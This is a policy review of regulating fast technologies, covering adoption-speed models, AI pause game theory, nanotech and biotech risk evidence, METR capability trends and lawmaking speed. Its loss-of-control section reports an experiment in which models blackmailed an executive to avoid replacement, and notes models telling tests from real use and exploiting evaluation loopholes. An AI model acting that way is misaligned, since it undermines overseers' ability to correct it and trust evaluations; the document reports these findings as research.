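AI-automated research would be a more serious problem for the argument. If AI systems did most of the work to improve AI, the change would happen inside a few companies, which would not have to wait for hospitals, schools or courts. Capabilities could jump while the rest of society changed little. Slow adoption would then do little to help legislators prevent harms that do not depend on wide use, such as the theft of a dangerous model or a developer's loss of control over one. Kapoor and colleagues take the possibility seriously. They see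 a growing gap between AI's rapid progress on tasks with easily verified answers and its progress on open-ended tasks. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by frontier agents. They plan to repeat the tests regularly, which seems wise because results about AI capabilities quickly go out of date.

Because adoption is slow, society would also lose less by slowing development. A researcher whom Tom Reed interviewed describes a large "product overhang", meaning that society could spend years learning to use existing models even if nobody trained a new one.

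### Slowing adoption in order to learn

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask how fast a society should adopt a technology that raises economic growth but may turn out to be disastrous. Their economy has many sectors, and each can use an old technology or a new one. If a disaster comes, it damages every sector that is using the new technology, and some of those sectors cannot switch back. These are the main variables, with the values from their numerical example:

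| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| O, N | A sector's output with the old or the new technology | Equal at the start |
| h, g | Yearly growth of O and of N | 2%; 2.6% or 3.8% |
| ρ | Rate at which people discount the future | 4% a year |
| μ | Probability that the technology will ever cause a disaster | 20% at the start |
| λ | Yearly rate at which the disaster arrives, if one is coming | 5% |
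| η | Chance that a sector cannot switch back | 50% |
| δ | Damage in a sector, as a multiple of N | 1 to 5 |

With these values, a sector should use the new technology when

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − h) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − g)]

The left side is the extra output the sector gains now. On the right, μλη is the yearly chance that a disaster arrives and traps the sector. The bracket is the resulting loss, which is all the future output of the old technology plus any damage that exceeds the new technology's output.

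Waiting helps because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. After twenty such years, that probability falls from 20 percent to about 8 percent. If the new technology grows at 2.6 percent, its annual yield then exceeds the old one's by about 19 percent of a sector's initial output. The expected loss, on the same scale, is about 16 percent in the least dangerous sector, which should therefore switch, and about 117 percent in the most dangerous, which should wait. Full adoption takes about 40 years.

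If the new technology grows at 3.8 percent instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster progress justifies slower adoption here because the damage grows with the technology's power, and because a short delay sacrifices little compared with the wealth to come. This result holds only if the potential damage is large. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the technology's output, Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth favours faster, though still gradual, adoption.

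Private firms would adopt the technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax equal to the expected damage they don't bear would correct this, but the government would need to know the damage in each sector. A cruder policy, which Acemoglu and Lensman call a regulatory sandbox, lets low-risk sectors use the technology freely and keeps it out of the others until a set date. They add that governments should update such policies as they learn more about the risks. Slow adoption would therefore still require governments to learn quickly.

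Several assumptions produce these long delays. If every sector could switch back to the old technology, η would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new one as soon as it became better. The two technologies also start out equal, so society loses almost nothing by waiting in the early years, and even the safest sector waits about 18 years. If the new technology were already well ahead, an earlier start would be justified. It also keeps improving whether or not anyone uses it, so the model supports gradual deployment more directly than a halt to research. The most important assumption is that people learn about the danger just by waiting.

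### Learning by using

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, instead assumes that harms come to light only through real use, and that wider use reveals them sooner. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of the model's two periods, and there is a one-in-four chance that it also does a harm of 4 in each period. Without learning, the expected gain is zero. Full adoption reveals by the second period whether the harm is real. If society can still abandon AI, it stops if the harm is real and otherwise gains 1 in the second period. Full adoption is then the best choice, with an expected gain of 0.75, ignoring discounting. If society cannot abandon what it has adopted, full adoption gains nothing on average, and the best choice is to adopt halfway at first.

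How much testing can reveal before a technology is released depends on the technology. Toxicologists can test a nanomaterial on cells and animals before anyone sells it, and drug companies test medicines on small groups of volunteers. Laboratory tests reveal less about how millions of people will use a general-purpose AI model, or how its use will affect schools and elections.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for both kinds of learning. In their model, a firm knows at least as much as the regulator and cannot undo what it has scaled up. It may also gain more from success, or suffer less from failure, than society does. They prove that an adaptive speed limit gives the regulator the best guaranteed result, whatever else the firm has learned. This limit caps how far the firm can scale up the technology in each period and changes as evidence arrives. A firm may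 go slower than the limit so that it can stop if bad news comes, and society benefits from that caution too.

In 2023 an open letter asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo consider the letter premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. But continuing to train them may still have been unwise, even though it turned out well. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not call for an immediate pause, and they leave it to democratic deliberation to decide where to set the limits, who should set them and how to enforce them.

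### The case for a pause

A pause reduces risk only if people learn something during it, and otherwise it adds risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) compares the risk a month's delay adds with the risk it removes. A pause prolongs exposure to the risk from existing AI systems, but safety research during the pause reduces future risk. If a month of research removes a twentieth of a future risk of 40 percent, it lowers that risk by roughly two percentage points, so the delay is worthwhile if current systems add less risk than that during the month.

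Waiting also postpones any protection that advanced AI could offer against other disasters, a drawback that McGinnis and *a simple model of agi deployment risk* both stress. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He concludes that, for people now alive, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. His models often favour moving quickly to artificial general intelligence and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully. In a note to the paper's online version, he acknowledges leaving out other important considerations, including the aim of minimising existential risk for its own sake. Anyone who gives much weight to future generations has a reason to wait longer.

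### Competition and enforcement

A country that pauses alone may lose its lead, which is close to the objection McGinnis raised against Joy. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, estimates how long such a pause could last before a rival caught up. In Gan's example, a leader six months ahead could pause alone for up to a year. The rival would take that long to close the gap because most of its progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and fewer of those remain to be learned as the gap narrows.

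If both countries pause and continue their safety research, neither falls behind. But nearly all the benefit depends on what happens after the pause. In Gan's starting scenario, an all-out race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A joint pause of 24 months lowers that to 7 percent if the first country to reach the most advanced AI can then end the danger for everyone, but only to 79 percent if the other country carries on and runs its own risks.

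Each country would also be tempted to cheat. Gan assigns a value of 3.2 to cheating successfully, 2.5 to a pause that both sides respect and 1.0 to an open race. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its programme and the race resumes. A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to remove the temptation, because cheating is then worth about 2.5 on average (0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2), no more than respecting the pause. At that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times out of three.

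The agreement becomes harder to police over time. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that starts cheating after two years needs less than six months to catch up, instead of twelve. Inspectors have to detect cheating sooner, which costs more. After about 19 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the countries gain from cooperating. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to about 32 months, and doubling it rules the agreement out from the start. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a pause of five years. Gan's dates depend on invented payoffs, but the mechanism is plausible, so a long pause would probably need limits on computing power as well as on models.

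Rival powers have previously agreed on limits they could verify, notably on nuclear weapons. But inspections can make a country less safe by exposing its secrets, a risk Gan leaves out. The negotiations might need few participants, since Reed's interviewee thinks that fewer than ten company heads and political leaders could substantially slow frontier development. That would make a pause easier to arrange, but a handful of executives would then be making a decision that belongs to legislatures, as Scheuerman fears.

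## What tests and measurements show about the technologies' speed and dangers

The case for agile government depends on whether a technology could do great harm before existing institutions respond, and the case for waiting depends on whether the danger would become apparent in the meantime. Warning time therefore matters most to a government. It is the time between a sign that officials could reasonably act on and the moment when serious harm becomes possible. Both warning time and the quality of the evidence differ enormously among the three technologies.

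### Molecular manufacturing since 1986

There is no agreed measure of progress towards molecular manufacturing, so checking old forecasts is about the best test available. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), expected it in the 2020s. Around the same time, the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, an American group that campaigned for early planning, thought it almost certain by about 2025. As of the end of 2026, nobody has built even a crude general-purpose molecular assembler.

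Laboratories have made progress on parts of molecular manufacturing. In 1989 researchers at IBM spelled out the company's name with 35 xenon atoms. In 2013 a group led by the chemist David Leigh built a molecule that joined amino acids in a set order, though far more slowly than a living cell does. But a gram of carbon contains about 5 × 10²² atoms, and a single microscope tip placing one atom a second would need more than a quadrillion years to assemble it. Eric Drexler proposed solving this problem by having machines build more machines first.

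Chemists disputed whether such machines could work. *Is the Revolution Real?*, a defence of the idea by the Foresight Nanotech Institute, which Drexler co-founded, recounts his argument with the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley. Smalley objected in 2001 that an assembler would need impossible "magic fingers" to hold every atom. In 2003 he accepted that something like an enzyme could do precise chemistry, but insisted that it would need water, which would rule out most of the products Drexler had in mind. The institute replied that many enzymes also work in organic solvents, and some in vapour. That is a good answer to Smalley's point about water, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a factory. A 2006 review by the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could reliably predict how fast or accurate such systems would eventually be.

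The most famous danger, runaway self-replication, comes from a calculation by Drexler. If a machine could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, and each copy did the same, the population would double 36 times in ten hours, reaching about 68 billion, and would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. The calculation leaves out the energy and raw materials a real replicator would need and the heat it would give off. Robert Freitas, a nanotechnology researcher, estimated in 2000 that replicators consuming the biosphere slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would take some 20 months to finish. Faster replicators would give off more heat and be easier to detect.

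Drexler later revised the scenario. In *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* (2004), he and Chris Phoenix argued that molecular manufacturing does not require free-living replicators. A desktop factory could make parts for another factory while relying on outside power, materials and instructions, much as machine tools make parts for other machine tools today. Someone could still deliberately build a runaway replicator, but they thought it would be difficult and have little practical use, and they worried more about weapons.

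In 1986, Drexler also feared that a state with assemblers could design and mass-produce new weapons too quickly for its rivals to catch up. The Foresight Nanotech Institute likewise thought that deliberately built weapons were the realistic danger, and it compared failing to develop the technology to unilateral disarmament. The arms-race scenario still rests on reasoning about a machine that does not exist. A government would probably have years of warning, because today's laboratory demonstrations are far from a working factory, although a secret military programme could hide some of the progress.

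### Toxic nanomaterials

The evidence about nanomaterials is less dramatic but much better. Poland and colleagues (2008) injected carbon nanotubes into the abdominal cavities of mice. Long, straight tubes caused inflammation and scarring similar to that from long asbestos fibres, while short or tangled ones did not. In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified one type of multi-walled carbon nanotube as possibly carcinogenic to humans, but found too little evidence to classify the others.

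The shape of a particle can matter as much as its chemistry, so "nanomaterials" is too broad a category for a safety judgement. Animal tests are valuable because human evidence would come late. Cancers caused by asbestos typically appear decades after exposure, so testing a new fibre on animals could give a regulator decades of warning before workers fall ill and the harm shows up in hospital records.

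### Reading and writing DNA

Biotechnology has the clearest measures of pace. The US National Human Genome Research Institute estimates that sequencing a human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and about $500 in 2022, counting routine production but not the development of new methods. On average, the cost halved roughly every 14 months. Most of these halvings came between late 2007 and early 2012, when new machines replaced the old ones and the cost fell from about $7 million to under $8,000. Over the following decade it fell only about fifteenfold.

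Writing DNA matters more to the dangers of biotechnology than reading it does, but its price has fallen less. Companies charged several dollars for each letter of a synthetic gene around 2000 and less than ten cents by the late 2010s. Neither price measures what biologists can do with DNA, because they still have to understand which sequences will work in a living thing.

AI can now design a complete, working virus, at least in an easy case. King and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Design of Novel Bacteriophages with Genome Language Models*, used AI models trained on genetic sequences to write whole genomes for viruses that infect bacteria. Their template was one of the smallest and best-studied genomes in biology. They tested about 300 designs in the laboratory, and 16 produced working viruses. These viruses do not infect people, and the models' developers had left viruses that infect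 animals and plants out of the training data.

The 1918 influenza and Covid-19 pandemics showed that a pathogen can kill millions, but it remains uncertain who could make one on purpose. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists in the 1990s, yet its attempts at biological weapons failed. Some people fear that better tools will remove the obstacles that stopped it.

### Mirror life

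Some biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like gloves. Natural proteins consist of left-handed amino acids, and natural DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror organism would use the opposite forms throughout. Chemists have made mirror versions of individual proteins, and some are promising as medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. A few laboratories had hoped eventually to build a whole mirror cell.

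In December 2024 Adamala and colleagues, a group of 38 scientists, warned in *Confronting Risks of Mirror Life* against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Some of the group had pursued that goal themselves. Immune systems recognise many invaders by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or destroy a mirror bacterium. The viruses and microbes that keep ordinary bacteria in check might also be unable to attack it. If it could also find enough food, it could cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants and spread through ecosystems with little to stop it. The group recommended that nobody create such an organism unless strong evidence emerged that it would be safe.

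The evidence on mirror bacteria is indirect because none exist to test. Researchers inferred how one would behave from experiments on mirror molecules and from the illnesses of people with defective immune systems. Whether it could feed itself in the wild is one of the less certain steps in that inference. A decisive experiment would require making a mirror bacterium, which the researchers don't want anyone to do.

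Scientists met in Paris and Manchester in 2025 to discuss the warning, and much of the argument there and afterwards was about which earlier steps to restrict. Ting Zhu, a chemist who makes mirror-image proteins, objected that a living mirror cell is still far off and that broad limits would sacrifice useful research on mirror molecules. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because both sides can oppose creating a mirror bacterium and still disagree about restricting research on mirror enzymes.

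Adamala and colleagues thought that creating a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away and would require large investment and major technical advances. That is an unusually long warning for a danger of this size, but it depends on their estimate of how difficult the work is, and AI-assisted biology could make it easier.

### Whether AI helps novices

Governments have also worried that chatbots will teach amateurs to make biological weapons. Researchers test this by giving one group an AI model and the internet, and another group only the internet, then comparing how well they perform. They call the difference uplift.

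The first studies found little evidence that AI helps people plan biological attacks. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), at the research institute RAND, had small teams plan imaginary attacks, and experts saw no significant difference between the plans of teams with and without AI. Patwardhan and colleagues (2024), at OpenAI, gave written tasks to 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 students. With access to GPT-4, those with doctorates scored 0.88 points higher for accuracy on a ten-point scale and the students scored 0.25 points higher, but neither difference was statistically significant.

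Later models did better on written and computer-based tasks. Götting and colleagues (2025) wrote difficult questions about practical virology. Expert virologists answered 22 percent of the questions in their own specialities correctly, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44 percent. In a small trial that Anthropic ran before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, people who used the model wrote plans that scored about 2.5 times as high as those of people with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as novices without them on biology problems that can be solved at a computer.

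One trial found no clear evidence that AI helps novices do laboratory work. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to do harmless laboratory tasks over eight weeks, either with AI or with the internet but no AI. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but the differences were not statistically significant. The pooled estimate is that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would mean that AI hurt, to 2.6.

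By 2025, AI had probably given novices much more knowledge but only a little more practical skill. This offers little reassurance, because so few people finished the tasks that the trial could have missed an effect large enough to matter, and an attacker needs to succeed only once. The models were also old by the time the results came out, since a careful trial takes months and developers release better models in the meantime.

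The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several developers added safeguards to their 2025 models because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices. It calls the general problem an "evidence dilemma" because early action may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma, but with less time between acting too early and acting too late.

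### How fast AI is improving

The best-known measure of AI progress comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. It measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person needs to do it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and it averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve to their successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

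P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where P is the agent's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, and b sets how steeply the chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon, h, is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. If b were 1, an agent with a horizon of four hours would succeed at 80 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of sixteen-hour tasks.

The time horizon of AI models has grown exponentially. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) puts it at under four minutes for the first versions of GPT-4, from 2023, and over five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and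 that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth if sustained for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 to 2025 | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 to 2025 | 89 days | 17 times |
| Latest estimate, November 2026 | About 3.6 months | 10 times |

The last two rows do not show that progress slowed in 2026, because METR changed its tasks and the 89-day figure covers a short period. The trend over several years is much more certain than any single figure. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

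Much of the uncertainty in AI time horizons comes from long tasks. In METR's January 2026 collection, 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those, and the other 26 times were estimates. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). A tenfold increase in the horizon may also represent more progress at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the data and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

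An AI with a week-long horizon also cannot necessarily do a week of anybody's job. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can usually check the answer, whereas a job involves colleagues, half-finished projects and unwritten goals. METR compares its human times to those of a new employee or an outside contractor. The gap between such tasks and real jobs matters in OpenAI's data on its own staff, where agents succeeded at 46 percent of delegated research tasks that would take people two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents did well at monitoring training runs but failed 75 percent of complex coding tasks in inference, the process of running a trained model.

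In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google discredit METR's charts. He compares the length of task that agents complete 80 percent of the time at those companies with estimates extrapolated from METR's data. He finds that the extrapolations are 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google, and says the gap at OpenAI widened between June and October. His comparison is a strong reason not to treat METR's time horizons as a forecast of what AI will do in an office, but a weaker reason to doubt that AI is improving fast, because the companies' messy tasks and METR's tidy ones measure different things.

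METR itself has found a similar weakness. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. Even so, the newest models had improved on that kind of task from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar".

### AI that speeds up AI research

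If AI systems improve AI, the pace of progress could change, and past trends would be a poor guide. The most direct evidence comes from METR staff who spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, interviewing employees and studying internal data. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

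The public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. If so, other causes alone would have raised the pace to only about 1.2 times its old level.

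METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR took no payment and had the right to reveal the removals. But legislators and other outsiders cannot check the removed evidence, so they have to take the report's central conclusion partly on trust.

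A single doubling in the pace of research also differs from a runaway process, in which each improvement brings the next one sooner. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, treats the finding as strong evidence that AI will automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence for a runaway. Researchers need computing power to test ideas as well as labour to think of them. A doubling without an obvious shortage of computing power counts against the strongest claims that hardware will limit progress, but it could still do so later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more alarmed. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away.

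In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, and that it was aiming for an automated researcher by March 2028. People at OpenAI still set the priorities and decide whether to deploy a system, but nobody outside the company knows how long they will continue to do so.

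### Loss of control

The greatest fear about AI is that people will lose control of systems that pursue their own goals. No real event closely resembles this, so the evidence consists of arguments, expert opinion and experiments on models.

People who worry about an AI takeover argue that a capable system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off and to gain resources, and that developers cannot yet verify what goals training has produced. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested part of this argument on 16 models from several companies. Each model acted as an email assistant in a fictional firm, where emails revealed that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Some models threatened to expose him, in as many as 96 percent of trials. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave the models few other options, and they knew of no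 such case in ordinary use. The experiment shows that models can choose harmful means to an end, but it does not show that one could escape and take over.

Experts disagree widely about how dangerous AI is. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Bengio and Hinton take the danger very seriously, while LeCun has called such fears preposterous. In late 2023, Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that advanced AI would have an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, and more than a third gave at least 10 percent. Only a minority of those invited replied, and people who build AI are not necessarily good at predicting its effects. The survey shows that many informed people are worried, but the 5 percent figure summarizes their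 opinions and is not a measured probability like an accident rate.

Tests of AI models are meant to warn of dangerous abilities, but they are getting harder to trust. Bengio and colleagues report that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. Warnings may also come late. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July 2026 models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

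Brinsa (2026) raises another concern in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic said in its public risk report in August that AI had sped up the company's research a good deal but had not yet doubled its pace. In a private version, which METR read, the central estimate was just short of a doubling, and a higher figure was considered plausible. The difference is small, but it affects whether the pace might already have doubled, which the public would want to know. METR published its own finding in November. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they would have grown by about 60 percent during the eleven weeks of its investigation.

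According to Mowshowitz, the acceleration in AI progress becomes clear only when unreleased models are included, and someone who looked only at released models could still argue that the rate had not changed much, apart from a single jump. A government that relies on public benchmarks will therefore tend to learn about a change later than the company that built the model.

### Jobs

AI could also do serious harm by replacing workers faster than they can find other work. Governments have economic data on this, but economists disagree about the cause of what the data show.

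Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen 13 percent relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown. The pattern fits the idea that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which young workers have, before it replaces experience.

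Other data from the same year showed much smaller effects. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records. Many of the workers used chatbots, but this had almost no effect on average earnings or hours. Researchers at Yale's Budget Lab found that the mix of American occupations was changing only slightly faster than it had after earlier technologies such as the internet, and that some of the change had begun before ChatGPT was released.

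These results can all be true, because a fall in hiring among a small group of young workers barely moves a national average, and a study of people who already have jobs misses those nobody hired. The cause of the fall is less clear, since interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT was released, and technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same firm, which rules out the possibility that exposed firms simply did badly, but firms may still have cut junior programmers for reasons unrelated to AI.

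All three studies also describe AI as it was in 2025 or earlier, when the longest time horizon METR had measured was a few hours, so they are weak evidence about agents that can finish a week's work. Payroll figures arrive monthly, so a government would notice a large fall in employment quickly. But working out whether AI caused it could take years, which matters because a recession and a permanent loss of occupations call for different remedies.

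### Comparing the warnings

The warning times in this table are rough judgements, and those for AI are the least certain. All of them hold only if somebody is looking for the sign and officials hear about it.

| Feared harm | Pace | Strength of evidence | Likely warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arms race or runaway replicators from molecular manufacturing | Far behind the forecasts of 2005; no agreed measure | Weak: calculations about machines nobody has built | Years, probably decades |
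| Disease from toxic nanomaterials | Varies by product | Strong for some fibres in animals; limited in people | Years or decades if regulators test early; none if they wait for illness |
| Mirror bacteria | At least a decade away, as estimated in 2024 | Moderate: inference from known biology, with no direct test | About a decade, less if AI speeds up the work |
| Biological attack by novices with AI | Sequencing costs halved about every 14 months from 2001 to 2022; AI models improve within months | Strong that pandemics kill; mixed on how much AI helps | Weeks or months from testing a model to its release; perhaps none before an attack |
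| Loss of control of AI | Task lengths double about every 3.6 months; research at one company about twice as fast | Contested: arguments, surveys and contrived experiments | Unknown; possibly months, with companies learning first |
| Rapid job losses from AI | Adoption slower than the growth in capability | Moderate for young workers in exposed jobs; cause disputed | Months to see a fall in jobs, years to agree on its cause |

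## How long democracies take to make laws and rules

A few months' warning is enough only if a government can act within that time. Researchers have timed laws and agency rules in some detail, but they mostly measure action speed. They also start timing at different points, which alone can change the result by years.

### Statutes in Brussels and Washington

The EU publishes the clearest figures. It passes most of its laws through the ordinary legislative procedure (OLP). Between 2019 and 2024, these laws took 17 months on average if the Parliament and the member governments agreed at first reading and 39 months if they needed a second, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *average length of time taken for files under the OLP* (2024). The Service's *Adoption of OLP acts* (2025) reports that 86 percent were agreed at first reading, which makes the overall average about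 20 months. Laws agreed at first reading took 18 months in the previous term, so the EU does not seem to be slowing down.

Negotiators keep first readings short by bargaining in trilogues, which are closed meetings between the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission, so some of the speed comes from limiting public debate. The measured time also leaves out the months or years of drafting before the Commission publishes its proposal, and the wait between the law's passage and the date when people must obey it.

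In *How party polarization makes the legislative process even slower* (2015), a summary of their research, Hughes and Carlson report that important bills took about 60 days longer when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency. The difference disappeared in periods when the parties were ideologically close. The full study, *Divided Government and Delay in the Legislative Process* (2015), covers the bills from 1949 to 2010 that got the most coverage in the *CQ Almanac*, a yearly record of Congress. Hughes and Carlson counted the days from each bill's introduction to its final passage, or to the end of the two-year Congress if it failed.

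Counting from a bill's introduction can overstate or understate how long a law took. Hughes and Carlson's example of a slow law is the health reform of 2010, which took 187 days. But the bill introduced at the start of those 187 days was about tax relief for military home buyers, and senators later replaced its text with the health reform. Underestimates are more common. Congress banned genetic discrimination by employers and health insurers in 2008, 16 months after the successful bill was introduced, but the first version dated from 1995. Unfinished bills expire at the end of each Congress, so a researcher who times only the last attempt misses the earlier ones.

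Averages for enacted laws also leave out the bills that never pass. Members introduced 16,601 measures in the Congress of 2019 to 2021 and enacted 2 percent of them, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *The work of the 116th Congress*. The Pew Research Center found that 44 percent of that Congress's laws passed in its final two months. The Congressional Research Service found that in every year of a three-decade period, Congress took an average of 11 days or less to send the president a bill after the final vote on a compromise text. Most of the delay therefore comes from bargaining and waiting rather than paperwork, and a deadline can shorten both.

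### Agency rules

American agency rules often take longer than European statutes. In *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined 16 significant rules from four agencies. These rules took just over four years on average from the agency's decision to start work until the final rule. The average was just over one year at the Securities and Exchange Commission, just over three at the Department of Transportation, five and a half at the EPA, and seven at the FDA, where a rule on prescription drug labelling took 13 years. These agency averages are rough because each covers only four rules, and GAO warned that the sample was not representative.

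Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for stronger regulation, studied a larger set of economically significant rules, roughly those that affect the economy by $100 million or more a year. It measured the time from when an agency first listed a rule in its public agenda. Legal Planet's *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016) reports that the average was about two and a half years, and almost four at the EPA. Rules that began with an extra round of early public comment took 4.4 years, according to Public Citizen's *Regulatory Delays Reach New Heights*, although agencies may use that step for harder rules. The workplace safety agency took more than 19 years to finish a rule on silica dust, which scars the lungs.

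### Testing ossification

Ossification is a claim about change over time, so slow rules alone do not prove it. Legal scholars had mostly supported it with case studies of a few troubled rules. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) instead collected every rule they could find that the Department of the Interior had issued through public notice and comment between 1950 and 1990. They chose Interior because its main agencies had existed throughout that period and regulated many subjects, from grazing and mining to endangered species. They matched the 2,718 final rules they found to the original proposals.

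Yackee and Yackee tested the theory that courts, presidents and Congress had overloaded rulemaking by the mid-1970s. They compared the Interior Department's rulemaking up to 1975 with its rulemaking afterward. If the theory were right, Interior should have issued fewer rules, abandoned more proposals, taken longer over the rest, and turned to informal substitutes. After 1975, it issued over 50 percent more rules a year and completed 88 percent of its proposals, compared with 89 percent before. Yackee and Yackee also saw no obvious rise in rules published without public comment, though they could not count every letter and press release an agency might use instead.

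The US Department of the Interior took longer to make rules from 1976 onward. Before then, it finished about 80 percent of its proposals within 200 days and 90 percent within a year. Afterwards, it finished about 40 percent within 200 days and 65 percent within a year, and it needed about two years to reach 90 percent. But fewer than 1 percent of all the rules took five years or more. Some of the extra time probably went into explaining the rules. The average final rule from the National Park Service grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because the agency had begun to answer the public's comments. A 1959 rule had addressed comments only with a statement that "all relevant matters presented" had been considered.

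The law professor Richard Pierce disputes the study's findings in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012). He points out that the study starts the clock when an agency publishes its proposal, although courts expect that proposal to be nearly final. Wendy Wagner and colleagues studied 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution and found that the agency spent an average of four years on a rule before proposing it and one and a half years afterward. Pierce also says that ossification was only ever supposed to affect controversial, high-stakes rules, of which there are about a hundred a year, so combining them with thousands of routine rules would hide the problem.

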